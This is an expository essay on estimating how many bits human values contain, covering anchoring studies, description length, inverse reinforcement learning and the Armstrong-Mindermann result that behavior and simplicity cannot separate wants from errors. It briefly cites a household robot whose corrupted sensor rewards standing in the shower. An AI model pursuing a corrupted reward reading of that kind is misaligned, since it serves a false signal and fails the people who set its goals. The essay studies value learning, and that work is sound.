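# Counting the bits in human values when behavior does not reveal what people want

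## What a count of the bits in human values is supposed to measure

A value bit count is the number of bits of information needed to specify what people want. Such counts appear in arguments about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely alternatives, and each further bit doubles the number of alternatives, so ten bits pick out one item from 1,024. If the count is large, developers have to get a lot of information into a system before it has the right goals. But anyone counting the bits needs to know what people want, and the main evidence for that is their behavior, which reflects both their wants and their mistakes.

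The price of a box of chocolates is a small example. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 business students six products. The students first said whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay. Either answer could lead to a real sale. For the Belgian chocolates, students whose digits were in the lowest fifth offered $9.55 on average, and those in the highest fifth offered $20.64.

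Psychologists call this anchoring. The gap in that one classroom may be larger than a repeat of the experiment would find. *Anchoring in Economics*, a meta-analysis of 53 studies of stated prices, found a moderate effect, smaller than early studies reported. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, which covers 2,601 effect sizes from the wider literature, found a large effect overall but a reduced or null one when the anchor was a random number. The size hardly matters here, as long as some people offer more after seeing a high irrelevant number. Do they want to pay prices close to numbers they have just seen, or do they want something else and make a mistake?

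Nearly everyone answers that it is a mistake. In *Three anchorings*, the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong compared this case with two others. In the first, a rude vendor gets a lower price than a polite one for the same chocolates, and Armstrong expected people to disagree about whether that is a bias. In the second, delicious chocolates sell for more than disgusting ones, which hardly anyone would call a bias. In all three cases, changing one detail changes the price, so the prices alone do not distinguish a mistake from a preference. People make that distinction using a judgment they already hold.

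Ariely and colleagues found that over 95 percent of the students valued a cordless keyboard above a trackball. Their rankings were steady, but the prices they gave moved with the anchor, their social security number. The experimenters concluded that consumers probably start with a range of acceptable prices rather than a definite figure. If so, there may be no true price for the anchor to distort, and even calling its effect a mistake requires an account of what the right answer would have been.

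### The complexity of value, and what people use it for

The idea that values have a size in bits comes from a thesis about their complexity, which Yudkowsky (2016) sets out in *Complexity of value*. According to the thesis, an AI system would need a large amount of data in its goals to do acceptably right things without looking any further at humans. "Large" here means that no short program generates the goals. For intuitive support, Yudkowsky uses the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures value for their own sake, including life, consciousness, beauty, friendship, freedom, novelty and good reputation. The items do not seem to reduce to one another. For example, adding a little freedom may make people a little happier, but a powerful system whose only goal was happiness would have no reason to keep anyone free if it could set brains directly to maximum happiness.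 The thesis is that the list is as irreducible as it looks, and that nobody could write it down in one page of Python code.

Given that capable systems can have any goals at all, three further claims would imply the thesis: values consist of many independent facts, no simple principle compresses those facts, and a specification with a small part missing loses most of its worth. Yudkowsky illustrated the last claim with a hypothetical 1,000-byte exact specification of worthwhile happiness. A system with 950 of those bytes might achieve none of the value, for instance because the missing 50 specified that somebody must be conscious to enjoy the result.

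The argument for incompressibility comes closest to mathematics. Most 1,000-byte strings have no shorter description. Yudkowsky put the share that compress to 990 bytes at under one in 1,024, but ten bytes are eighty bits, so the share is nearer one in 2^80. The argument applies to strings drawn at random, and evolution and culture did not produce human values that way. It is a reason to be suspicious of any one-line theory of value, but Yudkowsky granted that there is no central demonstration that all such theories fail.

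The thesis also leaves out "meta" solutions, such as a system that learns human values from labeled data or one that models what people mean, as Yudkowsky explained in a comment under Arbital's *Complexity of value*, a copy of the same text. A short learning rule that takes in a great deal of data about people is therefore not a counterexample. Yudkowsky also set aside the possibility of a very small computer program that replays whole evolutionary histories until a species like ours appears and then reads off its values, because it would take an unrealistic amount of computation and would create and discard a hundred billion intelligent species on the way. The usual mathematical measure of description length ignores running time, so such a program would make human values simple by that measure, and the thesis, strictly read, is only about descriptions that somebody could use in practice.

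People compare the size of human values, in bits, with the information that training supplies. A yes-or-no label on an example carries at most one bit, so a learner that starts with nothing and needs a million bits needs at least a million labels, and more if the labels convey overlapping information. Yudkowsky worries that labeled data may never contain the distinctions needed to determine all 1,000 bytes, and that leaving even 50 of them undetermined would be very bad. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a forum post, makes a similar comparison using dimensions instead of bits. It discusses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what an agent wants from what it does. If many independent quantities drive human behavior, the method needs an unreasonable number of samples, but if only a few do, the inference might be tractable.

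One commenter on the Arbital page argued that it makes little practical difference whether human values are fairly complicated or extremely complicated. In the commenter's view, all that matters is whether we are sure enough of a concrete specification to commit to it irrevocably, and we plainly are not. Someone replied with the example of a modest request, having a machine paint all the cars pink without filling the galaxy with pink cars. If even requests like this need a long specification, the difficulty arises well before anyone tries to settle humanity's long-term future. The reply seems right that size matters for such tasks, but the relevant size is that of the task and its side conditions, which could be much smaller than that of all human values.

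### Dividing behavior into wants and errors

Four formal terms from *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) help specify exactly what someone is counting. They fit a simplified chocolate buyer whom Armstrong described in *Anchoring vs Taste*. The buyer watches a film scene in which a wheel stops at either £0.01 or £100, then offers £1 for a bar of chocolate after the low number and £3 after the high one.

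- A *policy*, written π, is the full rule for what an agent does in every situation, including situations that nobody ever observes. Example: offer £1 after £0.01 and £3 after £100.
- A *reward function*, R, gives a score to each action in each situation. It is the formal stand-in for what the agent wants. Example: an offer of £2 scores 1 whatever the wheel shows, and every other offer scores 0.
- A *planner*, p, is a map from reward functions to policies, and it holds all of the agent's rationality, errors and biases. Example: find the offer with the highest score, then subtract £1 if the number was low or add £1 if it was high.
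- A *split* is a planner and a reward function that together produce the policy, so that p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann call it a decomposition. Example: the planner and the reward function just described, which between them yield offers of £1 and £3.

The same buyer's behavior can be split into a planner and a reward function in other ways. One reward function gives a score of 1 to an offer of £1 after the low number and to an offer of £3 after the high number, and 0 to everything else. A planner that always chooses the highest-scoring offer then produces exactly the same behavior.

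| | Reward function | Planner | Offer after £0.01 | Offer after £100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring as an error | £2 is the best offer, always | Takes the best offer, then shifts it by £1 toward the number | £1 | £3 |
| Anchoring as a want | £1 is best after a low number, £3 after a high one | Takes the best offer | £1 | £3 |

The information about the wheel must go in the planner if anchoring counts as an error, or in the reward function if it counts as a want. Counting the bits that describe "what this buyer wants" would therefore measure a different object in each row, even though both rows give the same prediction for every offer the buyer will ever make.

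A policy in this sense includes what a person has done, what they would do under manipulation or coercion, and what they would do in circumstances that will never arise. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows all of this. This generous assumption separates the difficulty about splits from the ordinary one of having too little data.

### Description length

The *description length* of an object x, K(x), also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x in a chosen programming language. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the example of a string of 10,000 ones. A one-line loop prints it, so the program needs only about fourteen bits to write the number 10,000, plus a small fixed number of bits for the rest. By contrast, a record of 10,000 tosses of a fair coin almost certainly has no description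 much shorter than itself. The definition also applies to functions, so the description length of a reward function is the length of the shortest program that takes in a situation and an action and returns the score.

*Conditional description length*, K(x | y), is the number of bits needed to produce x for someone who already has y. A long list of prices in dollars may take thousands of bits, but given the same list in pounds it takes only an exchange rate and an instruction to multiply. The two quantities fit together by a chain rule, which Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, states as

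K(x, y) = K(x) + K(y | x*) + O(1),

where x* is the shortest program for x and O(1) stands for an error that stays below a fixed bound however long x and y become. Describing two things together costs the first plus whatever the second adds to it. The rule applies directly to values, where one may ask how many bits a reward function adds for someone who already has the whole policy.

A *simplicity prior* assigns higher probability to hypotheses with shorter descriptions before any data come in. Bédard traces it to Ray Solomonoff's idea of feeding a computer random bits, as if from coin tosses, and asking how likely it is to output x. A given program of n bits comes up with probability 2^−n, so the shortest programs for x account for most of that probability. A hypothesis whose description is ten bits longer than its rival's therefore starts with roughly a thousandth of the rival's probability.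 This is a formal version of Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer the simpler of two explanations that fit equally well. The difference in length also determines how much evidence a learner needs, since a hypothesis k bits longer than its rival needs about k bits of favorable evidence to become equally probable.

All of this depends on a programming language, and the *invariance theorem* limits how much. For any two general-purpose languages there is a constant C such that, for every x,

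|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ C.

The constant depends on the two languages but not on x. Grünwald and Vitányi prove this with a compiler. Putting a LISP program that translates Java into LISP in front of the shortest Java program that prints x gives a LISP program that prints x. The LISP description length therefore exceeds the Java one by at most the length of the translator. A translator from LISP to Java bounds the difference in the other direction. If the two translators were 5,000 and 8,000 bits long, the description lengths of any object in the two languages would differ by at most 8,000 bits.

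Theorists can mostly ignore a fixed constant because it becomes negligible for long enough strings. But a count of the bits in human values concerns a single object, for which the constant may be large. Grünwald and Vitányi warn that the theory is about growing strings, and that merely stating an object's complexity as some number of bits means little. Delahaye and Zenil (2008), in *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity*, point out that one can always build a language in which a very short code word triggers a long program, and so reverse which of two strings counts as simpler. Armstrong and Mindermann note that the same trick works on splits, since in a sufficiently contrived language the single symbol "0" could stand for whichever split one favors.

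The usual answer is to insist on a reasonable language. In a 1965 passage quoted in *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010), Kolmogorov expected reasonable choices to disagree by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, which would make the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* almost unique. This was an unproven hope about the languages people would actually choose. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) still lists the choice of a reference machine among the field's outstanding problems. If Kolmogorov's guess is about right, a change of language would barely affect a count of millions of bits, but it could overturn a claim that one description of human values is 200 bits shorter than another.

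### The steps of a count

Anyone who produces a value bit count makes the following choices, whether or not they write them down.

1. Choose the object to describe. It might be a policy, a reward function, or a planner and a reward function together, for one person or for humanity, exactly or only well enough for some purpose.
2. Choose a split of the behavior into wants and errors, which fixes the particular reward function and planner.
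3. Choose a programming language, and choose what to take as given.
4. Measure the description length of the object in that language, given those things.

The count can change enormously depending on what one takes as given. Dearnaley, in *Kolomogorov complexity of human values*, asks how much more data about humans a system would need if it already had a language model and a crawl of the internet, reasoning that developers will have both anyway. A commenter on the post calls this the relative complexity of values and expects it to be much lower than the absolute complexity. In the notation above, it is K(values | internet) rather than K(values). Dearnaley also wants a description that a mildly superhuman system could unpack in practice, which in effect limits computing time.

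K(x) is hard to measure because no program can compute it for every x. One can still find a description of x and report its length, but this gives only an upper bound, since someone may later find a shorter description. File compressors give bounds of this kind, and so does any estimate that starts from the size of a genome or a shelf of books.

These are familiar problems, and a careful author can handle them by naming the language, listing what is given and calling the result an upper bound. But an author can easily choose a split without noticing, because "human values" sounds like the name of a single reward function. For the chocolate buyer, it could mean the reward function that always prefers £2 or the one that follows the wheel. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that neither complete knowledge of behavior nor a preference for short descriptions picks out the split that people would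 endorse.

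## What behavior and simplicity can settle about the split

Suppose an observer knows what a person would do in every possible situation and exactly how that person turns wants into actions (the person's planner). Behavior then narrows the reward function to a limited and well-understood family of candidates, but does not determine it completely. An observer who must also infer the planner is in a far worse position, and preferring short descriptions does not solve this problem.

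### When the planner is known

Economists call this easier problem dynamic discrete choice, and computer scientists call it inverse reinforcement learning. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the standard models in the two fields are equivalent. In both, an agent in state s takes an action a, receives a reward r(s, a), and moves to a next state s′ with a probability that depends on s and a. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by β, a number between 0 and 1.

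The usual planner in these models is *noisily rational*: better actions are more likely, but the agent sometimes takes worse ones. The policy therefore gives each action a probability, whereas the chocolate buyer's policy picked one offer in each situation. The probability is

π(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ_b exp Q(s, b).

Here Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β E[V(s′)] is the reward for the action plus the discounted expected value of the state it leads to, and V(s) = log Σ_b exp Q(s, b) is the value of state s.

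Many reward functions produce the same policy under this planner. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward to

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − β E[Φ(s′)].

This change is called *potential shaping*. It raises Q for every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), because the extra value of the next state cancels the subtracted term. The factor exp Φ(s) then appears in both the top and the bottom of the fraction and drops out, so the choice probabilities don't change.

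For example, take someone who is either at home or at the gym, with β = 0.9 and Φ(home) = 0.

| Reward for | Staying home | Going to the gym | Staying at the gym | Going home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shaped with Φ(gym) = 10 | 0 | −10 | 2 | 10 |
| Shaped with Φ(gym) = −10 | 0 | 8 | 0 | −10 |

All three rows produce the same behavior, and in each one, going to the gym, staying for one step and returning home is worth −0.1 in total. Yet the middle row seems to describe a person who hates going to the gym and loves leaving it, and the bottom row seems to describe the reverse.

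Kang explains that under the noisily rational planner, with the amount of noise fixed, two reward functions of this form give the same policy only if they differ by potential shaping. (If the noise could vary, doubling both the rewards and the noise would also leave the policy unchanged.) Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With |S| states and |A| actions, the reward function contains |S| × |A| numbers, but the policy contains only |S| × (|A| − 1) independent numbers, since the probabilities in each state must add up to one. Behavior therefore leaves one number per state undetermined, which is the value of Φ in that state.

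One member of the family can be constructed without any insight into the agent. It sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of its probability, r₀(s, a) = log π(a | s). If every state has value 0, then Q(s, a) = log π(a | s) and V(s) = log Σ_b π(b | s) = log 1 = 0, which is consistent with the assumption. The planner therefore returns exactly π. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this a "trivial estimator" because it fits any behavior perfectly.

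*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) shows that r₀ is the true reward shaped with Φ = −V. Shaping shifts the total value of every policy by the same amount, so r₀ gives the correct difference in value between any two policies. A researcher who knows the planner can therefore still rank policies without finding the true reward function.

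The ranking holds only for the same discount factor and the same environment. Suppose the gym door jams, so that trying to go home leaves the person where they are. The original reward function and the one in the middle row of the table, which were indistinguishable before the door jammed, now predict different behavior. Under the original, the person will mostly stay, since staying scores 1 and trying to leave scores 0. Under the other, they will keep pushing at the door, since each try scores 10.

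Researchers usually remove the ambiguity by fixing one number per state, the reward of a chosen *anchor action*, often at zero. The ratios of the choice probabilities give the differences in Q between actions, the anchor fixes the level of Q, and subtracting the value of the next state leaves the immediate reward. Rawat and Rust describe a model of people reading serialized fiction in which the anchor is to stop reading, with a reward of zero. Van der Laan and colleagues generalize the method so that it requires only the average reward in each state under some reference policy.

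Kang describes the anchor as a normalization rather than a restriction, while Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". The gym example supports both descriptions. Choosing staying home and going home as the anchors, each worth zero, gives the top row of the table, and choosing staying home and staying at the gym gives the bottom row. Either choice fits the behavior perfectly, but at most one gives the right prediction when the door jams.

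More evidence can replace an anchor. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that rewards are identifiable up to a constant if one observes the agent in two environments whose transitions differ enough. One can also assume that the reward depends only on the state, but Kang shows that a popular method built on this assumption also needs deterministic transitions, enough connections between states, and training that reaches its exact optimum.

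These methods are useful in practice despite the remaining ambiguity. Rawat and Rust describe a 360-million-parameter model of route preferences that Google Maps researchers fitted to 110 million trips. It improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. Someone counting bits could also accept the ambiguity, for example by agreeing to count the bits needed to describe the shortest reward function in the family.

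But the family itself depends on the planner. If the planner is perfectly rational, the ambiguity is larger, since a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. If rewards can also depend on the next state, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that one can also move reward between possible next states without changing a noisily rational policy, as long as the expected reward of each action stays the same. People seem to discount the future less regularly than by a constant factor β, and for such agents *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) derives a different form of shaping. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out the ambiguity for the most common planners. The true relation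 between human preferences and behavior, they stress, is far too complex for any simple planner to capture fully, so nobody can give the observer the right one.

### When the planner is unknown

Armstrong and Mindermann drop the assumption that anyone knows the planner. In their setting scores lie between −1 and 1, any map from reward functions to policies counts as a planner, and a split is *compatible* with a policy π if p(R) = π. Their Theorem 1 has two parts:

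- For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π.
- For every planner p and every policy π that p can produce, there is a reward function R with p(R) = π.

To prove the first part, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π for every R, including the one in question. The second part holds by definition, since a planner can produce π only if it returns π for some reward function.

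Even complete knowledge of behavior rules out no reward function. The chocolate buyer might want to pay £2, to pay as much as possible, or to own no chocolate, and for each of these wants, some planner leads to offers of £1 and £3.

Requiring planners to respond to what the agent wants excludes those that ignore their input, but it does little by itself to narrow down which reward functions are compatible with π. Suppose a planner p returns π for one particular reward function R and a perfectly rational policy for every other reward function. It responds to nearly every change in what the agent wants, yet it still makes R compatible with π. This planner is contrived, because it has to contain a copy of R to compare with its input. Most people would want to reject it for that reason, and a simplicity prior is an attempt to turn that reaction into a rule.

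Statisticians call this *non-identifiability*, meaning that different hypotheses predict exactly the same observations, so no amount of such data can separate them. Armstrong and Mindermann distinguish three sources of it. The first is harmless, because adding a constant to a reward function, or multiplying it by a positive number, does not change what is best. The second includes ambiguities like potential shaping, which can shrink or vanish when the observer sees the agent in enough environments. The third is irrationality, and the ambiguity it causes need not shrink, because the policy in Theorem 1 already covers every situation and leaves no further environment to try. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) gives a related example. A learner that misperceives its payoffs takes the same actions as an accurate learner whose options pay off at different rates, so an observer who sees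 only actions cannot tell them apart.

A compatible split gives the observed policy a probability of one, and an incompatible split gives it zero. Observing the policy therefore rules out the incompatible splits but does not change the relative odds among the compatible ones, which depend entirely on the prior. Armstrong and Mindermann connect this to David Hume's argument that facts about what is cannot establish what ought to be without an added assumption. Here, the behavior is the fact and the reward function is the conclusion.

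### Acting on a guessed reward

Someone might accept all this and still hope to act well enough, for instance by choosing actions that are tolerable under most of the candidate reward functions. There is a limit to how well that can work. The *regret* of a policy is how much reward it loses compared with the best possible policy for the same reward function:

Reg(π, R) = V*_R − V^π_R,

where V^π_R is the expected total reward under R for someone who follows π, and V*_R is the highest total that any policy achieves. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved a bound for learners whose reward readings may be wrong in any way at all. Armstrong and Mindermann carry it over to the case of an unknown planner:

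max_R Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ max_{π′, R} Reg(π′, R).

Here π is the policy of the agent trying to help, not of the person being observed. For any policy the helper follows, there is some reward function under which that policy is at least half as bad as the worst possible case across all policies and reward functions.

The proof pairs each reward function R with its mirror image, which is −R in Armstrong and Mindermann's setting. Theorem 1 leaves both possible. Suppose that under R the best policy earns M, the worst earns m, and the helper earns v. Under −R, the best policy earns −m and the helper earns −v. The helper's regret is therefore M − v under R and v − m under −R. These add up to M − m, so at least one of them is at least half of M − m. Choosing the R with the largest M − m gives the bound.

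Suppose a task lasts ten steps, and each step offers one action that scores 1 under R and another that scores −1. Totals range from −10 to 10, so the largest possible regret is 20. A helper who alternates between the two actions earns 0 under both R and −R, so the regret is 10 either way, which is the best guarantee available. A helper who guesses R and maximizes it has a regret of 0 if the guess is right and 20 if the truth is −R. Perfect hedging therefore limits regret to half the maximum, as in the bound, while acting fully on a wrong guess can produce the maximum.

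Everitt and colleagues give the example of a household robot whose reward sensor reads the maximum whenever it stands in the shower. Staying there could be a mistake because the reading may be false, but leaving to bake cakes could also be a mistake, because the shower may really be good and the reading for cakes false. They add that the result is not surprising, because when every possible corruption is allowed, nothing connects the observed reward to the true one. Their positive results all assume some connection, for instance that the designers have made sure the readings are correct in certain places.

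The bound also concerns the worst case. It shows that behavior alone cannot rule out a sensible guess going badly, but not that this is likely. Judging some reward functions more likely than others requires a prior, and the obvious candidate is a simplicity prior.

### The degenerate splits

A simplicity prior heavily penalizes complex reward functions that have no connection with behavior, but barely penalizes simple ones. For example, Armstrong and Mindermann call the planner that always returns π the *indifferent planner* and write it p_π. By Theorem 1, it is compatible with any reward function, including one whose scores fill a table with a million random bits. Describing that pair takes about a million bits more than describing π, so the prior gives it almost no probability. A reward function that fits into a line of code adds only that line to the description, however little it has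 to do with the person.

The simplest pairs are *degenerate splits*, which one can build mechanically from the policy without understanding the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann give three. Besides the indifferent planner, they use the *greedy planner* p_g, which takes the action with the highest immediate score, and its opposite −p_g, which takes the action with the lowest. They also define a reward function R_π that gives 1 to the action π prescribes in each situation and 0 to every other action.

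| Split | The buyer's wants | How the planner produces the offers |
|---|---|---|
| (p_π, 0) | None: every offer scores 0 | Returns £1 after a low number and £3 after a high one, whatever the scores |
| (p_g, R_π) | 1 for offering £1 after a low number or £3 after a high one, 0 for anything else | Takes the highest score: £1, then £3 |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | −1 for offering £1 after a low number or £3 after a high one, 0 for anything else | Takes the lowest score: £1, then £3 |

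The same check works for any policy. The planner p_π returns π for every reward function, including the zero reward function. R_π always gives the highest score to the action that π prescribes, so p_g(R_π) = π. Flipping the sign of the scores and choosing the lowest instead of the highest selects the same action, so −p_g(−R_π) = π too.

The interpretation of the chocolate buyer that treats anchoring as a want is the split (p_g, R_π). It is similar to the log-policy reward, which also relabels what the agent does as what the agent wants. Unlike (p_g, R_π), the log-policy reward comes with a planner that the researcher already knows to be right, so it can still rank policies correctly.

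None of the three is a plausible account of a human being. The person never makes a mistake under (p_π, 0) or (p_g, R_π), since their regret is zero in every situation. Under (−p_g, −R_π), they always take the worst possible action and lose one unit of reward each time.

### Why a simplicity prior does not exclude them

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument starts from any compatible split, including the one that people would endorse, and turns it into a degenerate split with a few cheap steps. They define six basic operations:

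- f₁ takes a planner and adds the zero reward function to make a pair.
- f₂ takes a reward function and adds the greedy planner to make a pair.
- f₃ takes a pair (p, R) and applies the planner to the reward function, which gives the policy p(R).
- f₄ takes a pair (p, R) and flips both signs, which gives (−p, −R). The planner −p treats any reward function as p would treat its negative.
- f₅ takes a policy π and makes the indifferent planner p_π.
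- f₆ takes a policy π and makes the reward function R_π.

Composing these functions turns any compatible split into each of the degenerate ones. F₁ = f₁ ∘ f₅ ∘ f₃, read from right to left, applies the planner to the reward function to get π, turns π into an indifferent planner, and adds the zero reward function, which gives (p_π, 0). Similarly, F₂ = f₂ ∘ f₆ ∘ f₃ gives (p_g, R_π), and F₃ = f₄ ∘ f₂ ∘ f₆ ∘ f₃ gives (−p_g, −R_π). F₄ is the double sign flip f₄.

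In a sensible programming language these conversions should be short programs. Taking the highest score, for example, requires only a loop over the actions, a comparison, and some storage for the best one so far. Armstrong and Mindermann turn this into a definition. A language L is *c-reasonable* if none of the four conversions ever lengthens the shortest description of a pair by more than c bits:

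K_L(F_i(p, R)) − K_L(p, R) ≤ c for every pair (p, R) and every F_i.

Proposition 7 then follows. Let (p, R) be the simplest split compatible with π. Applying F₁ to it gives (p_π, 0), which in a c-reasonable language is at most c bits longer than (p, R). The same reasoning with F₂ and F₃ gives the same bound for the other two splits.

The result holds because applying the planner to the reward function in any compatible split gives π, so no compatible split can be much shorter than π itself. A degenerate split consists of π and a little extra code, so it is close to the minimum. If the simplest compatible split took 1,000,000 bits and c were 500, all three degenerate splits would take between 1,000,000 and 1,000,500 bits.

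Proposition 8 compares a split (p, R) with its negation (−p, −R). If (p, R) is compatible with π, then so is (−p, −R), since the two sign changes cancel. In a c-reasonable language, (−p, −R) is at most c bits longer than (p, R). It is also at most c bits shorter, because flipping the signs again gives back (p, R). A split and its negation therefore have nearly the same length, and this applies to the *intended split*, the one that agrees with human judgments about which acts are mistakes.

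Suppose the buyer's best offer is always £2 and the planner shifts it toward the number on the wheel. In the negated version, £2 scores −1 and every other offer scores 0. The planner picks the offer with the lowest score, which is £2, and shifts it by £1 as before. In code, the two versions differ by one comparison sign and one minus sign. Yet a helper who acted on the negated reward function would try to keep the buyer from paying £2. This is the case in which the helper in the ten-step task lost all 20 points, and preferring the simpler version offers little protection against it.

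### Counting running time as well

Description length ignores running time, so it does not penalize the split (p_g, R_π) for being slow. To score a single action, R_π runs the whole policy and checks whether the action matches, and the greedy planner needs a score for every action. With 1,000 possible actions, one decision therefore requires running the policy 1,000 times. Perhaps a measure that penalized slow programs would rank the degenerate splits lower.

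In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider two such measures. Both add up the lengths of a program for the planner and a program for the reward function. Kt then adds the logarithm of the time the two programs take to run together, while KT adds the running time itself. Their Proposition 10 is that the three degenerate splits remain close to the simplest under both measures, though for two of them this requires an extra assumption.

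A penalty on running time does not disadvantage the split (p_π, 0), because its planner doesn't use its input and so takes about as long to run as π does. This split alone is a problem for anyone who hoped that such a penalty would fix the simplicity prior.

For the other two splits, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that a planner can read the source code of the reward function it receives, rather than only querying it for scores. They write R_π as a recognizable wrapper around the code for π, and they write a greedy planner that first checks for that wrapper. If the wrapper is there, the planner runs π once and returns the result. Otherwise it searches for the highest score in the usual way. It always returns the same output as the ordinary greedy planner, but for R_π it takes about as long as running π. The paper only sketches this proof.

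The assumption that planners can read source code can matter much more under KT than under Kt. Without it, the greedy planner runs the policy once per action, which multiplies the running time by the number of actions. Under Kt, a factor of 1,000 adds only about ten bits, because the measure takes the logarithm of running time. Under KT, the full extra time counts, so the penalty could be enormous. Someone who rejects planners that read source code can therefore use KT to rule out (p_g, R_π) and (−p_g, −R_π), but (p_π, 0) remains.

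Other repairs fail for simpler reasons. A limit on the complexity of the reward function alone favors (p_π, 0), whose reward function is as simple as possible, and a limit on the planner alone favors (p_g, R_π), whose planner is a short search. Armstrong and Mindermann also report the suggestion that the planner and the reward function should be about equally complex. This excludes all three degenerate splits, but other degenerate splits spread the complexity evenly. One of them divides all situations into two groups by a simple rule, with the indifferent planner in one group and the greedy planner with R_π in the other. For the chocolate buyer, the offer after a low number would then be a reflex and the offer after a high number a desire. This may not be the simplest split with the required balance, but Armstrong and Mindermann see no reason to think that a sensible one would be simpler.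 They add that most such suggestions they had heard came from a wish to escape the result rather than from a principled view of planners and rewards.

### How much depends on a reasonable language

Theorem 1, the regret bound, and the check that the three degenerate splits reproduce π are mathematical results that do not involve programming languages, and anyone who accepts the setting has to accept them. Propositions 7 and 8 also have valid proofs, but they apply only to c-reasonable languages. They follow largely from the definition of such languages, which already assumes that the conversions take few bits.

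Every general-purpose language is c-reasonable for some c, at least if the planners and reward functions are themselves programs, because one can write out the four conversions and put them in front of whatever program generates the pair. Armstrong and Mindermann leave it to judgment how small c must be, and call a language reasonable if its c seems "intuitively low enough".

A rough figure is easy to get. In Python, the conversion F₁ can be written as

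`lambda p,R:(lambda _:p(R),lambda s,a:0)`

which is 39 characters, or 312 bits at eight bits per character. Similar one-liners for F₂ and F₃ take about 80 characters each, and F₄ takes about 60. With a little extra code to connect the pieces, c comes to perhaps 700 bits, and a terser language would need fewer. Beside a policy that covers everything a human being might ever do, 700 bits is very little.

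Under a simplicity prior, a 700-bit difference in length is a factor of 2^700 in probability. Proposition 7 guarantees that no compatible split is more than c bits shorter than the degenerate ones, but it does not guarantee that the degenerate ones are the shortest. If the intended split were the shortest by only 50 bits, a simplicity prior would favor it by a factor of about a thousand trillion, and Proposition 7 would still be true.

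One can even construct a language in which this happens by adding to Python a single keyword, H, that stands for the intended split. The intended split then takes one character. The degenerate split (p_π, 0) is now short as well, since one can write it by applying F₁ to H, but it is still about 300 bits longer. The conversions are as short as they were before, so the new language is just as c-reasonable as Python, yet its simplicity prior overwhelmingly favors the intended split. Armstrong and Mindermann's contrived language with the symbol "0", by contrast, fails their definition because all other splits are extremely long in it, which makes conversions away from the favored split long too.

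Most people would call H a cheat, because whoever added the keyword had to know the intended split already and put that knowledge into the language instead of the program. The same problem arises in science. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that an equation that is simple in one coordinate system may be complicated in another, so a prior based on simplicity reflects background knowledge and choices about representation. If someone found a language in which the intended split came out shortest, we would have to ask how much knowledge of human wants its designers had built into it.

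Later papers tend to state the result without this condition. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites it for the claim that simplicity biases are not enough to recover an agent's true preferences in general, and Skalse and Abate describe it as an impossibility result for learners that favor joint simplicity of planner and reward. Both summaries are fair if "simplicity" means description length in an ordinary language and the intended split is longer than the degenerate ones in that language. Propositions 7 and 8 do not establish the second condition, which Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture separately and support with evidence about how people judge one another's mistakes.

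## Whether the intended split costs bits beyond the behavior itself

Describing a degenerate split takes barely more bits than describing the behavior it reproduces. The intended split reproduces the same behavior, but it also specifies which acts are mistakes and how large each mistake is. If specifying the mistakes lengthens the description, someone with a complete record of a person's behavior would still need more bits to learn what the person wants; otherwise, the record is in principle enough.

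Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that, in a reasonable language, the intended split is not close in length to the shortest split compatible with a human policy (Conjecture 9). Their arguments are mostly qualitative, because anyone who could define human judgments about rationality precisely enough for a proof would probably already have an algorithm for finding the intended split.

### The detail in judgments of bias

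To account for anchoring, a split has to specify how strong the bias is, why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how much it affects each individual rather than the average of a sample. A split also determines the person's regret in every situation. This regret is trivial under the degenerate splits but varies from one situation to the next under the intended split, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the intended split carries a lot of numerical information about bias. They add that people underestimate this because spotting a mistake feels easy. Social skills also feel easy but are very hard to write down as an algorithm.

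This shows that the intended split takes many bits to describe, but so does the policy, which already contains much of the detail about anchoring. If a high number raises offers for chocolate more than offers for wine, the policy includes that difference because it describes what people offer. It does not specify the right price, which is needed to measure the error.

A variant of the chocolate buyer example shows the difference. Suppose the wheel can stop at any whole number of pounds w from 0 to 100, and the buyer always offers 1 + w/50 pounds, so the offers run from £1 to £3. If the buyer wants to pay £2, the error is w/50 − 1, which takes 101 different values. Anyone who has the formula for the offers needs only the number 2 to compute all of these errors.

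However, the formula does not contain the £2. If anything, 1 + w/50 suggests that the right price is £1 and that the wheel always pushes the offer up. So the shortest description of the behavior points to the wrong split, even though specifying the errors takes very few bits beyond the behavior. A real person would have many reference points like the £2. Conjecture 9 depends on whether some short rule generates them all from the behavior or a description has to list them one by one.

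### Disagreement about what counts as a mistake

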